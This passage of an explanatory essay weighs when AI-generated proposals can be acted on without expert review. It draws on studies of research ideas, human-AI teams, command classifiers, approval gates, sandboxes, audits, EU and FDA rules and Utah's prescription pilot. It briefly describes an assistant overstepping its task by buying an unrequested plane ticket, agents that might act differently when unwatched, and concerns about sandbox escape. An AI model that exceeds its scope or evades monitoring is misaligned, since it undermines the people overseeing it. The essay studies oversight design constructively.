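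The reviewers also seem to have cared much more about whether an idea was exciting than whether it was feasible. Their overall scores had a correlation of 0.85 with excitement and 0.10 with feasibility.

### What happened when experts carried out the ideas

A year later, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to turn ideas from the earlier study into finished projects, and assigned them 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones at random within each person's preferred topics. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the central method, and they spent an average of 103 hours each. Each wrote a short paper, and 58 reviewers wrote 181 reviews, again without knowing whether an idea came from a person or an AI.

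| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. They fell about 1.0 points more for novelty, 1.3 more overall, and 1.8 more for both excitement and effectiveness. The AI ideas ended up scoring lower than the human ideas, but with only 43 projects, those final differences could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ideas, but it does not establish that the AI ideas were worse.

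The early scores were also a poor guide to which individual ideas would turn out well. The correlation between an idea's overall score before and after the work was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. Disagreement among reviewers at both stages would tend to hide a modest relationship, so a larger study might still find one. But anyone who had used the early scores to choose which ideas to fund would probably have done little better than by picking at random.

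Reviewers of the untried ideas often assumed that a method would work, or said that everything depended on whether it did. Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether it had worked, and they also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measurements and heavy computing requirements. Most of these weaknesses were already in the original ideas, but the reviewers of those ideas had overlooked them.

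Some AI proposals also called for more than the researchers could deliver. One included a dataset that did not exist. In another, native speakers of several languages were to rate a model's answers, and reviewers were enthusiastic about this. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the change. Six AI ideas had planned human evaluations dropped in this way, but the gap remained when Si and colleagues excluded them.

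The way the AI system chose its ideas may have contributed to the gap. It picked from thousands based on how promising they looked on paper, which can favour overrated ideas, as with the approval-directed scheduler. The gap may be smaller for newer systems or in other fields, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is old by 2026 standards and all the ideas concerned how to word instructions to language models.

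The manager could also overrate the plan without fixed rooms. He or she might read in a one-page summary that no theatre will ever stand empty, and not ask who moves a surgeon's special equipment between rooms until somebody tries to run a day of surgery this way.

### Experts reviewing work on their own questions

Experts can be much more confident when they see finished work on a question they know well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credits for experiments. Researchers who had spent months on these questions for the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions.

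The reviewers rejected both studies, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but they drew broad conclusions from small tests. One agent was looking for signs inside a model that new data differed from its training data. After a few failed attempts, it concluded that no such signs would help, which the reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy. When the team repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent made nearly all the same kinds of mistake.

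The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But Kirgis and colleagues consider the papers unambiguously poor, and have released the reviews so that others can judge. The reviews show only that experts can identify weak work when they know the question and can see the experiments. They don't test whether experts can recognise a good approach they would never have considered, because the agents' early hypotheses were similar to the ones the human researchers had started with.

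Experts were worse at predicting what the agents would get wrong. Before seeing any results, twelve of the project's collaborators gave a median 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix, but the agents resolved all but one of the problems they ran into. The serious mistakes were in the reasoning, but someone who relied on these predictions might have spent most of her time checking the code.

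### When a person's final say makes decisions worse

Even a capable reviewer can make an AI's decisions worse by overruling correct ones. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The paper reports each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

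Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. The losses came mainly from tasks in which people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27). Tasks that involved creating content had a gain (g = 0.19), though it could be due to chance.

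When people were better than the AI alone, the combination of the two beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better alone, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. For example, in two experiments with the same design, the AI was right 73% of the time. People identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI's help. They detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with help, so they would have done better by accepting all of the AI's answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

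*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the same analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023, which suggested that the problem might be fading. But the losses reappeared in a much larger update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combinations fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

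AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for this update. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, so errors may remain. They found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, though other features of those experiments may explain the difference.

If the manager is worse than the scheduler at predicting delays, her adjustments will probably make its timetables slower on average. Her veto could still be worth having, because it may block a timetable that would have injured a patient, even if it makes a hundred others slightly worse.

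*Confirmation bias* describes a 2021 study in which Liu and colleagues tested human–AI teams on three difficult tasks, using cases unlike anything the AI had learned from. The teams did no better than the AI alone, even though people might be expected to be most useful in such cases.

### Teaching people to see what the AI sees

Reviewers might judge unfamiliar solutions better if they could learn the ideas behind them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. They searched its internal calculations for patterns that corresponded to particular plans, and kept those that contained something missing from human games and that another AI could learn from examples.

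The team turned these patterns into chess puzzles for four leading grandmasters, including Vladimir Kramnik and Hou Yifan. The players first tried some puzzles on their own, then studied AlphaZero's moves and part of its calculations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often than they had at the start.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero prepared to advance a pawn in front of its own king, which ordinary chess advice discourages. A grandmaster who had suggested something else saw the plan and called the pawn advance "not natural". After being taught the idea, the same player found AlphaZero's move in two later puzzles based on it. The teaching did not always work. With another idea, a grandmaster chose the right move before the lesson but missed a similar opportunity afterwards.

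Four players are a very small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. The researchers also selected ideas that looked teachable, so other ideas, perhaps including whatever lay behind Move 37, may be harder to teach.

A more serious problem with applying this outside chess is that agreement with the AI may not show good judgment. Schut and colleagues counted agreement with AlphaZero as success, which is reasonable because the program has shown its strength by winning games. A hospital could train its manager in the same way until she agreed with the scheduler, but she might only have learned to approve its plans. As with Schulman's quiz, she could do well after a misleading lesson. The hospital would need to test her on plans whose results it already knew, including bad ones, to find out whether she could tell good plans from bad.

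### AI help in finding errors

An AI can also act as a critic, pointing out possible mistakes for a person to confirm. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One AI reviewer identified that a paper had put numbers in the wrong order and so reported a physiologically impossible value. Another was the only reviewer to flag that a paper described a device as having no protective layer but also being sealed in a coating.

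Anyone who knows the subject can confirm such mistakes in a minute or two once somebody has pointed them out. If a critic warned the theatre manager that there were too few recovery beds, she would not have to trust it, because she could count the beds herself.

Critics are less useful when they don't separate serious problems from trivial ones. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, an AI reviewer never accepted a draft from the agents in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but it listed the most damaging ones among many minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both of the agents' papers were poor, so we can't tell whether the reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper.

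Help can also make people correct an AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rises. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found this for the kinds of help they tested in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, using 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks related to AI safety.

Seeing an AI's answers can make a reviewer more accurate overall even though she catches fewer of the AI's mistakes, because most of the AI's answers are right. Suppose an AI judges 100 cases and gets 20 wrong. Without seeing its answers, a reviewer is right on 55 of the 80 cases the AI got right and 10 of the 20 it got wrong, for a total of 65. After seeing them, she is right on 74 of the 80 but only 4 of the 20, for a total of 78. Her accuracy has risen by 13 points, but using the AI alone would still be slightly more accurate, with 80 cases right.

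The form of AI assistance seems to matter. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) sent people only the cases in which an AI had low confidence and gave them AI assistance with those. According to *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), this approach did better than people or AI alone at checking facts, but simply showing people the model's outputs was often ineffective. Shi and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks and found that the ways of combining judgments were, on average, only a little better than the better of people or AI alone. They also found that people and AI make different enough mistakes to leave considerable room for improvement.

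### Commands, plans or results

People can review an AI's individual commands, its plan or the results of its work. The evidence is weakest for asking them to approve individual commands. A classifier caught far more of the dangerous commands than people did, and adding careless human approval to the classifier helped very little. People are still useful for saying whether they meant to allow something, but only if the software asks rarely enough for them to think about the answer.

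Plans are a better unit for human review because people do push back on them, and reading a whole plan can reveal a bad combination of steps that each look harmless. But the experiments with research ideas suggest that even experts are poor at predicting how well an untried plan will work. The manager should therefore spend less effort on scoring the plan without fixed rooms and more on questions she can answer, such as which patients it could harm, what assumptions about staff it depends on, and whether the hospital could go back to the old timetable on Wednesday.

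Reviewing results seems to be the best way to judge whether an unfamiliar solution is good. Reviewers found faults in finished projects that earlier reviewers had missed in the proposals. None of these studies compared commands, plans and results with the same people and the same work, so the ranking is tentative. Results from real patients also come too late to protect anyone from a plan that does harm on its first day. The manager could instead ask for a simulation of last winter's operations under the new plan, including the days when two surgeons were ill, and review its results before deciding whether anyone should try the plan.

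## When a novel proposal may be acted on without expert review

A simulation of last winter's operations takes time to build and study, and the hospital's existing delays continue in the meantime. Review is worthwhile if the harm it prevents outweighs that wait, the reviewer's time and the good proposals she wrongly rejects.

### When review pays

Let h be the chance that a proposal is harmful, L the loss if it is, and B the benefit if it is good. If the hospital acts without review, its average result is (1−h)B − hL. A reviewer stops a share d of harmful proposals (her catch rate) and a share f of good ones (her false rejection rate), and each review costs c, including the cost of delay. With review, the average result is

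(1−h)(1−f)B − h(1−d)L − c.

Subtracting one from the other shows that review improves the average result when

h·d·L > (1−h)·f·B + c.

The left side is the harm that review prevents. The right side is the benefit lost when the reviewer rejects good proposals, plus the cost of reviewing.

Suppose h is 1%, B is 100, f is 3% and c is 5. The right side is then 0.99 × 0.03 × 100 + 5, or about 8. These numbers are illustrative, but the two catch rates in the table come from Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, in which testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands and a classifier stopped 89%.

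| Loss if harmful | Catch rate | Harm prevented | Cost of review | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.136 | 13.6 | about 8 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 0.136 | 1.36 | about 8 | No |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 8.9 | about 8 | Only just |

With these numbers, even a careless reviewer is worth having once the loss exceeds about 5,900, while the better check is worth having from about 900. Adding the reviewer after the better check is much harder to justify. In the experiment, the testers would have stopped only six dangerous commands out of 1,053 that the classifier missed, so the loss would have to be well over 100,000 before their review was worthwhile.

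The inequality compares review with acting unreviewed, but the hospital can also refuse a proposal. If the loss is 20,000, acting without review loses 101 on average. The careless reviewer reduces this to about 82, but refusing the proposal would still be better. With the better check, the same proposal gains about 69 on average. So a good check can make it reasonable to try proposals that a hospital with a poor check should refuse.

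### What novelty does to the test

The manager can estimate h for the next day-case timetable from the last five hundred, but she has no such record for the plan without fixed rooms. With a loss of 1,000 and a catch rate of 13.6%, review is worthwhile if h is 10% but not if it is 1%. If she can't tell which figure is closer to the truth, she can't use the test to decide whether to have the plan reviewed.

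The catch rate probably falls too, since even experts are poor at predicting how well untried ideas will work. The manager may also reject more good plans because they look odd. If f rises to 30%, the right side of the inequality rises to about 35, and the careless reviewer is no longer worth using even when the loss is 10,000.

The inequality shows only that this reviewer adds little, not that novel proposals need less review. The proposal may still be too dangerous to try. The hospital can find a better way to check it, reduce the possible loss, or refuse it.

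Averages are also a poor guide when a single loss would prevent all later gains. Suppose each of a company's decisions has a 99.9% chance of gaining 100 and a 0.1% chance of losing 50,000 and bankrupting the company. Each decision gains about 50 on average, but after 1,000 decisions the company has only about a 37% chance of still existing. Adding the profits it would have made later to L makes L so large that the answer depends almost entirely on a guess about h.

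### Caution and its price

People who favour caution argue that a hospital can usually adopt a plan later but can't always undo one. Waiting a month to adopt a good plan loses a month of benefit, while acting at once on a bad plan may kill a patient. This argument is strong when somebody will use the month to learn more about the plan. If the plan just sits in a queue, the hospital will know no more about it after a month.

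Refusing good solutions also does harm, though the harm is harder to see. Suppose the plan without fixed rooms would let the hospital treat ten more patients a week, and that one in 500 of them would otherwise die while waiting. A year's delay would lead to about one death. Nobody would file an incident report, because no one could say which patient the plan would have saved. A manager who has to explain accidents but not delays will probably be too cautious.

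Review also costs money that a hospital or company could use elsewhere. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight accounted for 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, compared with 20 to 25% for the AI model's processing. If the cost of oversight is proportional to the number of reviews, halving the number of reviews would cut these running costs by more than a third. The figure describes one kind of agent and doesn't measure how much harm the reviewers prevented. The executive wants banks to record where a checkpoint catches serious problems and where it only adds delay.

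The designs below are meant to provide options between full review and none. Some reduce the possible loss, and others gather evidence about a proposal before much depends on it.

### Sorting by reversibility and impact

The most common design reserves human review for actions that could do serious or lasting damage. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an "approval gate" that first blocks any action on a list of dangerous actions, then allows any on a list of low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. Developers draw up the lists by considering whether each action can be undone and how much damage it would do if it were wrong.

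A novel proposal usually matches neither list, so it goes to a person by default. This is sensible as long as the low-risk list has no entry as broad as "any Python program". Huang and Zhou warn that coarse categories block safe actions and that very fine ones are hard to maintain.

The gate also depends on people being able to tell in advance what is reversible. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an assistant to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The purchase was reversible at first, but nobody checked in time. Shavit and colleagues recommend that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval. Someone also has to do that review while the action can still be reversed.

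Spielberg and Azaria (2021), in *The Concept of Action Criticality in AI Safety*, suggest using people's preferences to decide which actions an AI system may take without asking. A model gives each action a "criticality" between 0 and 1, according to its potential harm. Several people then say whether they would want a household robot to ask before each of a set of sample actions, and the majority answer counts for each action. The developer sets a criticality threshold so that, for example, 95% of the actions that people wanted to approve lie above it.

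Suppose people want a robot to ask permission before taking 100 of 1,000 sample actions, and the threshold flags 95 of them along with 200 harmless ones. The robot then asks 295 times instead of 1,000, and carries out five of the 100 without asking. Spielberg and Azaria accept many unnecessary questions. For example, their model might treat adding detergent to the laundry as critical because detergent is dangerous in a salad.

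They also give an example of the opposite error. "Put the baby on the balcony" contains no dangerous verb or object, but it could be deadly in freezing weather. They suggest that the owner list people and things so valuable that the robot must always ask before doing anything involving them. The hospital could do the same for children's operations. But the 95% applies only to actions like those in the sample, which leaves out any kind of action that nobody thought to label.

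### Limiting what can go wrong

A developer can also reduce the damage an action could do by running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment. Huang and Zhou use the term "blast radius control" for combining a sandbox with caps on how often an agent can call other services and how much it can spend.

These limits reduce L in the test. If an agent can lose at most 500 and has a 1% chance of doing so, even a perfect reviewer prevents an average loss of only 5, which is less than the cost of review in the example. The agent can then try strange ideas without asking. Huang and Zhou say this is why Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent, can offer a fully automatic mode.

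A limit on losses can replace expert review only if it covers every important kind of loss. A spending cap, for example, doesn't stop an agent from sending a patient's diagnosis to the wrong person. If the agent runs in a sandbox, the sandbox must also be secure. Shavit and colleagues doubted that existing sandboxes could contain highly capable agents, and asked how a developer could test a sandbox against such an agent without risking a real escape.

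Tight limits make an agent less useful, and success in a sandbox may not carry over to the real world. A simulation can show that a hospital would have shorter delays without fixed operating rooms, but only if it includes problems such as surgeons who are always late. The next step could be a small release, in which three operating theatres try the plan for a month while the other seven carry on as before.

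Starting small relies on problems appearing before the plan expands. A plan that never fills the six recovery beds when three theatres use it might fill them by noon when ten do. Some harms also take longer than a month to appear, like the blindness that followed cancelled eye appointments in England. The hospital should therefore set the size and length of each stage according to what could go wrong and how soon anyone would notice. It also needs to write down in advance what would make it stop, because otherwise it may respond to a disappointing month by continuing for another.

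### Auditing a sample

When an agent takes thousands of similar actions, people can review a random sample of them afterwards. Suppose 1% of the actions are harmful and an auditor examines 20 a week. If she recognises every harmful action she sees, she has about an 18% chance of finding one in a given week. She would have to examine about 300 actions to have a 95% chance, or about 2,200 if she recognises only 13.6% of the harmful ones.

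Audits therefore suit frequent actions that each do little damage. They work only if the hospital can tolerate the harm done before the audit and problems recur often enough for a sample to include them. A timetable that nobody has proposed before may appear only once. An auditor who checks one timetable in twenty at random has a 95% chance of missing it, so she should sample unusual ones more heavily.

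Shavit and colleagues suggest giving users a ledger of everything an agent has done, which lets them see far more than they could approve beforehand. They also suggest pausing long-running agents periodically until a person reviews and reauthorises them. These pauses limit how long a mistake can continue, but don't protect against an action that does all its damage in a second.

### Autonomy earned by a record

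A hospital could also relax review once a system has performed well for long enough, as the Singapore guidance on agents recommends. If n independent cases have produced no serious failures, a common rule of thumb puts the failure rate below 3/n with 95% confidence. That limit is 1.2% after 250 such cases and 0.1% after 3,000.

Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on the size of the loss. If the loss is 1,000, a perfect reviewer prevents an average loss of only 1 per case, so the hospital could reasonably stop reviewing. If the loss is 100,000, she prevents an average of 100 per case, and review is still well worth doing.

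The rule of thumb also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only 13.6% of failures, 250 clean reviews provide about as much evidence as 34 perfect ones. The record also has to come from the same system doing the same kind of work. A new version of the scheduler may behave differently from the old one, and an agent that can detect when people are watching may act differently once they stop.

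A track record provides little evidence about novel proposals, so the hospital would still need to review any timetable that differs too much from earlier ones. Someone would also have to decide how large a difference requires review.

### The EU's rule on human oversight

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, and its *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely.

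Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output. A high-risk system may act on a proposal no expert has seen, as long as somebody can step in effectively. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

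These duties do not apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026, extended the deadlines. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the start dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

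Many agents may never fall under the rule. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most of the Act's duties cover only high-risk systems, and that an agent doesn't necessarily count as one. It also finds the oversight rules ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. A stop button is little help if an agent finishes its work before anyone understands what it is doing. Still, the requirement to match oversight to autonomy could lead a regulator to expect prior approval where stepping in later would be too late.

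### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews some changes to medical AI before they are made. A company can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely impact. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without another submission.

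*Final Guidance* (2025), an FDA webinar on an earlier edition of the same guidance, gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The system's plan allows the company to retrain the AI to work faster, provided that the AI's accuracy at detecting lesions and ruling them out stays above set levels. If the company makes the AI 20% faster and tests show equivalent accuracy, it can release the new version after documenting the change, even though no one at the FDA has examined that version.

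If the company then wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, it has to make a new submission to the FDA, because the plan didn't mention doses. A planned change that misses its performance target will probably need a new submission too.

The FDA approves a range of changes and the tests they must pass, and the company checks each change against them. Only changes within that range can skip further review. This allows some novelty, since nobody knows exactly what a retrained model will look like, but it excludes changes that nobody planned for. FDA officials advise companies to include only a few specific changes that they can test, and to set clear boundaries for automatic updates. Companies also have to assess the combined effect of all the changes, which helps prevent several acceptable changes from adding up to an unacceptable result.

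The scheme depends on the tests measuring what matters to patients. It also covers changes to the device rather than its individual results, so a doctor may still have to decide whether a highlighted patch of tissue is cancer.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing a scheme in which doctors are meant to stop reviewing routine prescription renewals. An AI system from the company Doctronic asks patients about their health and renews prescriptions that a licensed professional has already written. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the pilot covers 190 common medicines and excludes painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections. Doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. After that, the AI sends renewals in that class straight to the pharmacy but passes uncertain cases to a doctor.

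The pilot combines an approved list with autonomy earned through a track record. The AI can't start a new drug or change a treatment, so its proposals are among the least novel decisions in medicine. But the patient's condition may have changed since the last prescription. In April 2026 the state's Medical Licensing Board asked for the pilot to be suspended, arguing that a renewal requires a fresh assessment of doses, side effects and interactions with other drugs. The board had learned of the agreement only after the state made it.

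TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's results for the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a lab result. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of these referrals too cautious.

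For every 1,000 requests, that makes about 65 renewals that a doctor would have held back for more information, and about 87 unnecessary referrals. Once review ends, those 65 patients would get their medicine anyway. The figures show that doctors' review still had some value, but not how many of these patients would be harmed without it, because a doctor may want another test without having found a mistake.

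The threshold of 250 is also low for detecting rare dangers. If one renewal in 1,000 caused serious harm, doctors would have about a 78% chance of seeing no such case among the first 250. Doctronic also reports a 99.2% match with doctors' treatment plans in 500 urgent-care cases, but it reviewed those cases itself, and they involved a different task.

Utah's AI office replied to the state medical board that doctors review every recommendation during the pilot's first phase. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) describes the AI as renewing prescriptions without a doctor, which better fits the later stage. In early July the pilot was still running and the board still wanted it halted. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Utah waived the legal requirements that would have blocked the pilot, and that the FDA had signalled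 it did not plan to intervene.

State officials hope the pilot will lower costs and stop patients from missing medicines while they wait for a doctor. Delay is also a risk for someone who needs a daily blood-pressure pill. But a review of 250 cases can't establish that the scheme will be safe once it grows. Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, warned that a company may later change a tool significantly without the scrutiny it received at first. The FDA's change plans guard against this by permitting only a stated set of changes to a particular device.

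### Rules that developers write for their models

Developers also give their models written rules about when to act alone. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows the model to reach unusual conclusions in its reasoning but asks it to very strongly prefer conventional, expected behaviour. If Claude finds itself reasoning towards something that most people would consider seriously wrong, it should suspect the argument. The constitution also asks Claude to take special care before destructive actions, since that is when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. Anthropic expects to allow more autonomy as trust grows, but sets no figure comparable to Utah's 250 prescriptions.

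OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec relies more on prior agreement. A user or developer sets the scope of a task, including acceptable side effects, and the model should stay within it. When side effects are uncertain, the model should prefer actions that disrupt little and that people can easily reverse. The model may therefore choose unfamiliar steps within the agreed scope without asking about each one.

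Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but training may not fully produce that behaviour. They also rely on the model to recognise when a conclusion is unusual or a side effect falls outside the agreement. A gate in separate software doesn't depend on that judgment, though it can only stop what its designers thought to include.

### Experiments without a scientist's approval

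Some laboratories already run experiments designed by an AI after only automatic checks. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for Ginkgo's automated laboratory, aimed at making a protein more cheaply outside living cells. Software checked that the equipment could carry out each design, robots ran those that passed, and the model used the results to plan the next round. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures and brought the cost of producing the protein 40% below that of the previous best method.

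People chose the goal, equipment and available ingredients, and they still prepared materials and supervised the work, but they did not have to judge whether each mixture was worth trying. A bad mixture usually wastes a small amount of liquid, so L is tiny and having a scientist review every mixture would use far more resources than it saved. The same arrangement would be reckless in a laboratory where an AI could order any DNA sequence, because checking that the equipment can make a sequence provides no evidence that it is safe to make.
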